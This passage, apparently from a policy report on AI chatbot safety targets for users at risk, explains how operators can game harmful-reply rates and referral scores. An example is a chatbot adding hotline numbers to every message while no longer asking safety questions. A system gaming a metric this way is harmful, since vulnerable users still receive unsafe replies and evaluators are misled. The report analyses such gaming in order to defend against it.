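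Companies can also game a target. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 at-risk turns (2%). If the developer widens the definition of "at-risk" to include 9,000 milder messages that the model handles well, the rate drops to 0.2% and meets the assistant's target of 1 in 456, but users still receive the same 20 harmful replies. A limit on harmful replies per million users is harder to game this way, because counting more messages as at-risk doesn't change the number of harmful replies.

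Counts also have a weakness, since an operator can lower them by looking less hard. Referral scores are even easier to manipulate. A chatbot could score 100% by adding a hotline number to every message, even if it stopped asking the questions a clinician would ask. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all replies to prompts that warranted a crisis resource contained a question, often a safety check. Afterwards, only 13% did. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to improve a score, but a referral measure would not have detected the drop in questions. The Institute warns that a company can raise its benchmark result without removing the underlying harm. Outside evaluators should therefore keep some test cases secret and check random samples of live conversations.

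The companion's target may also be too strict to verify before launch. Showing with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 45,600 at-risk turns would take about 137,000 independent tests with no failures, compared with about 1,400 for the assistant's original target. Simulated users aren't realistic enough for such a precise result to be meaningful. After launch, a companion with a million users would have more than 180 million at-risk turns a year, but people could read only a tiny sample of them.

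When nobody can verify a target, operators are more likely to claim falsely that they have met it. To avoid this, an operator can publish both the limit it is aiming for and the limit its evidence supports. Before launch, this might be "target 1 in 45,600, tested to 1 in 1,000". The operator could then release the companion to a small number of users, with session limits and human review, and admit more only as the tested figure improves. If that figure stops improving well short of the target, the operator should reduce the number of at-risk turns the companion has to handle alone, such as by bringing in human support sooner.
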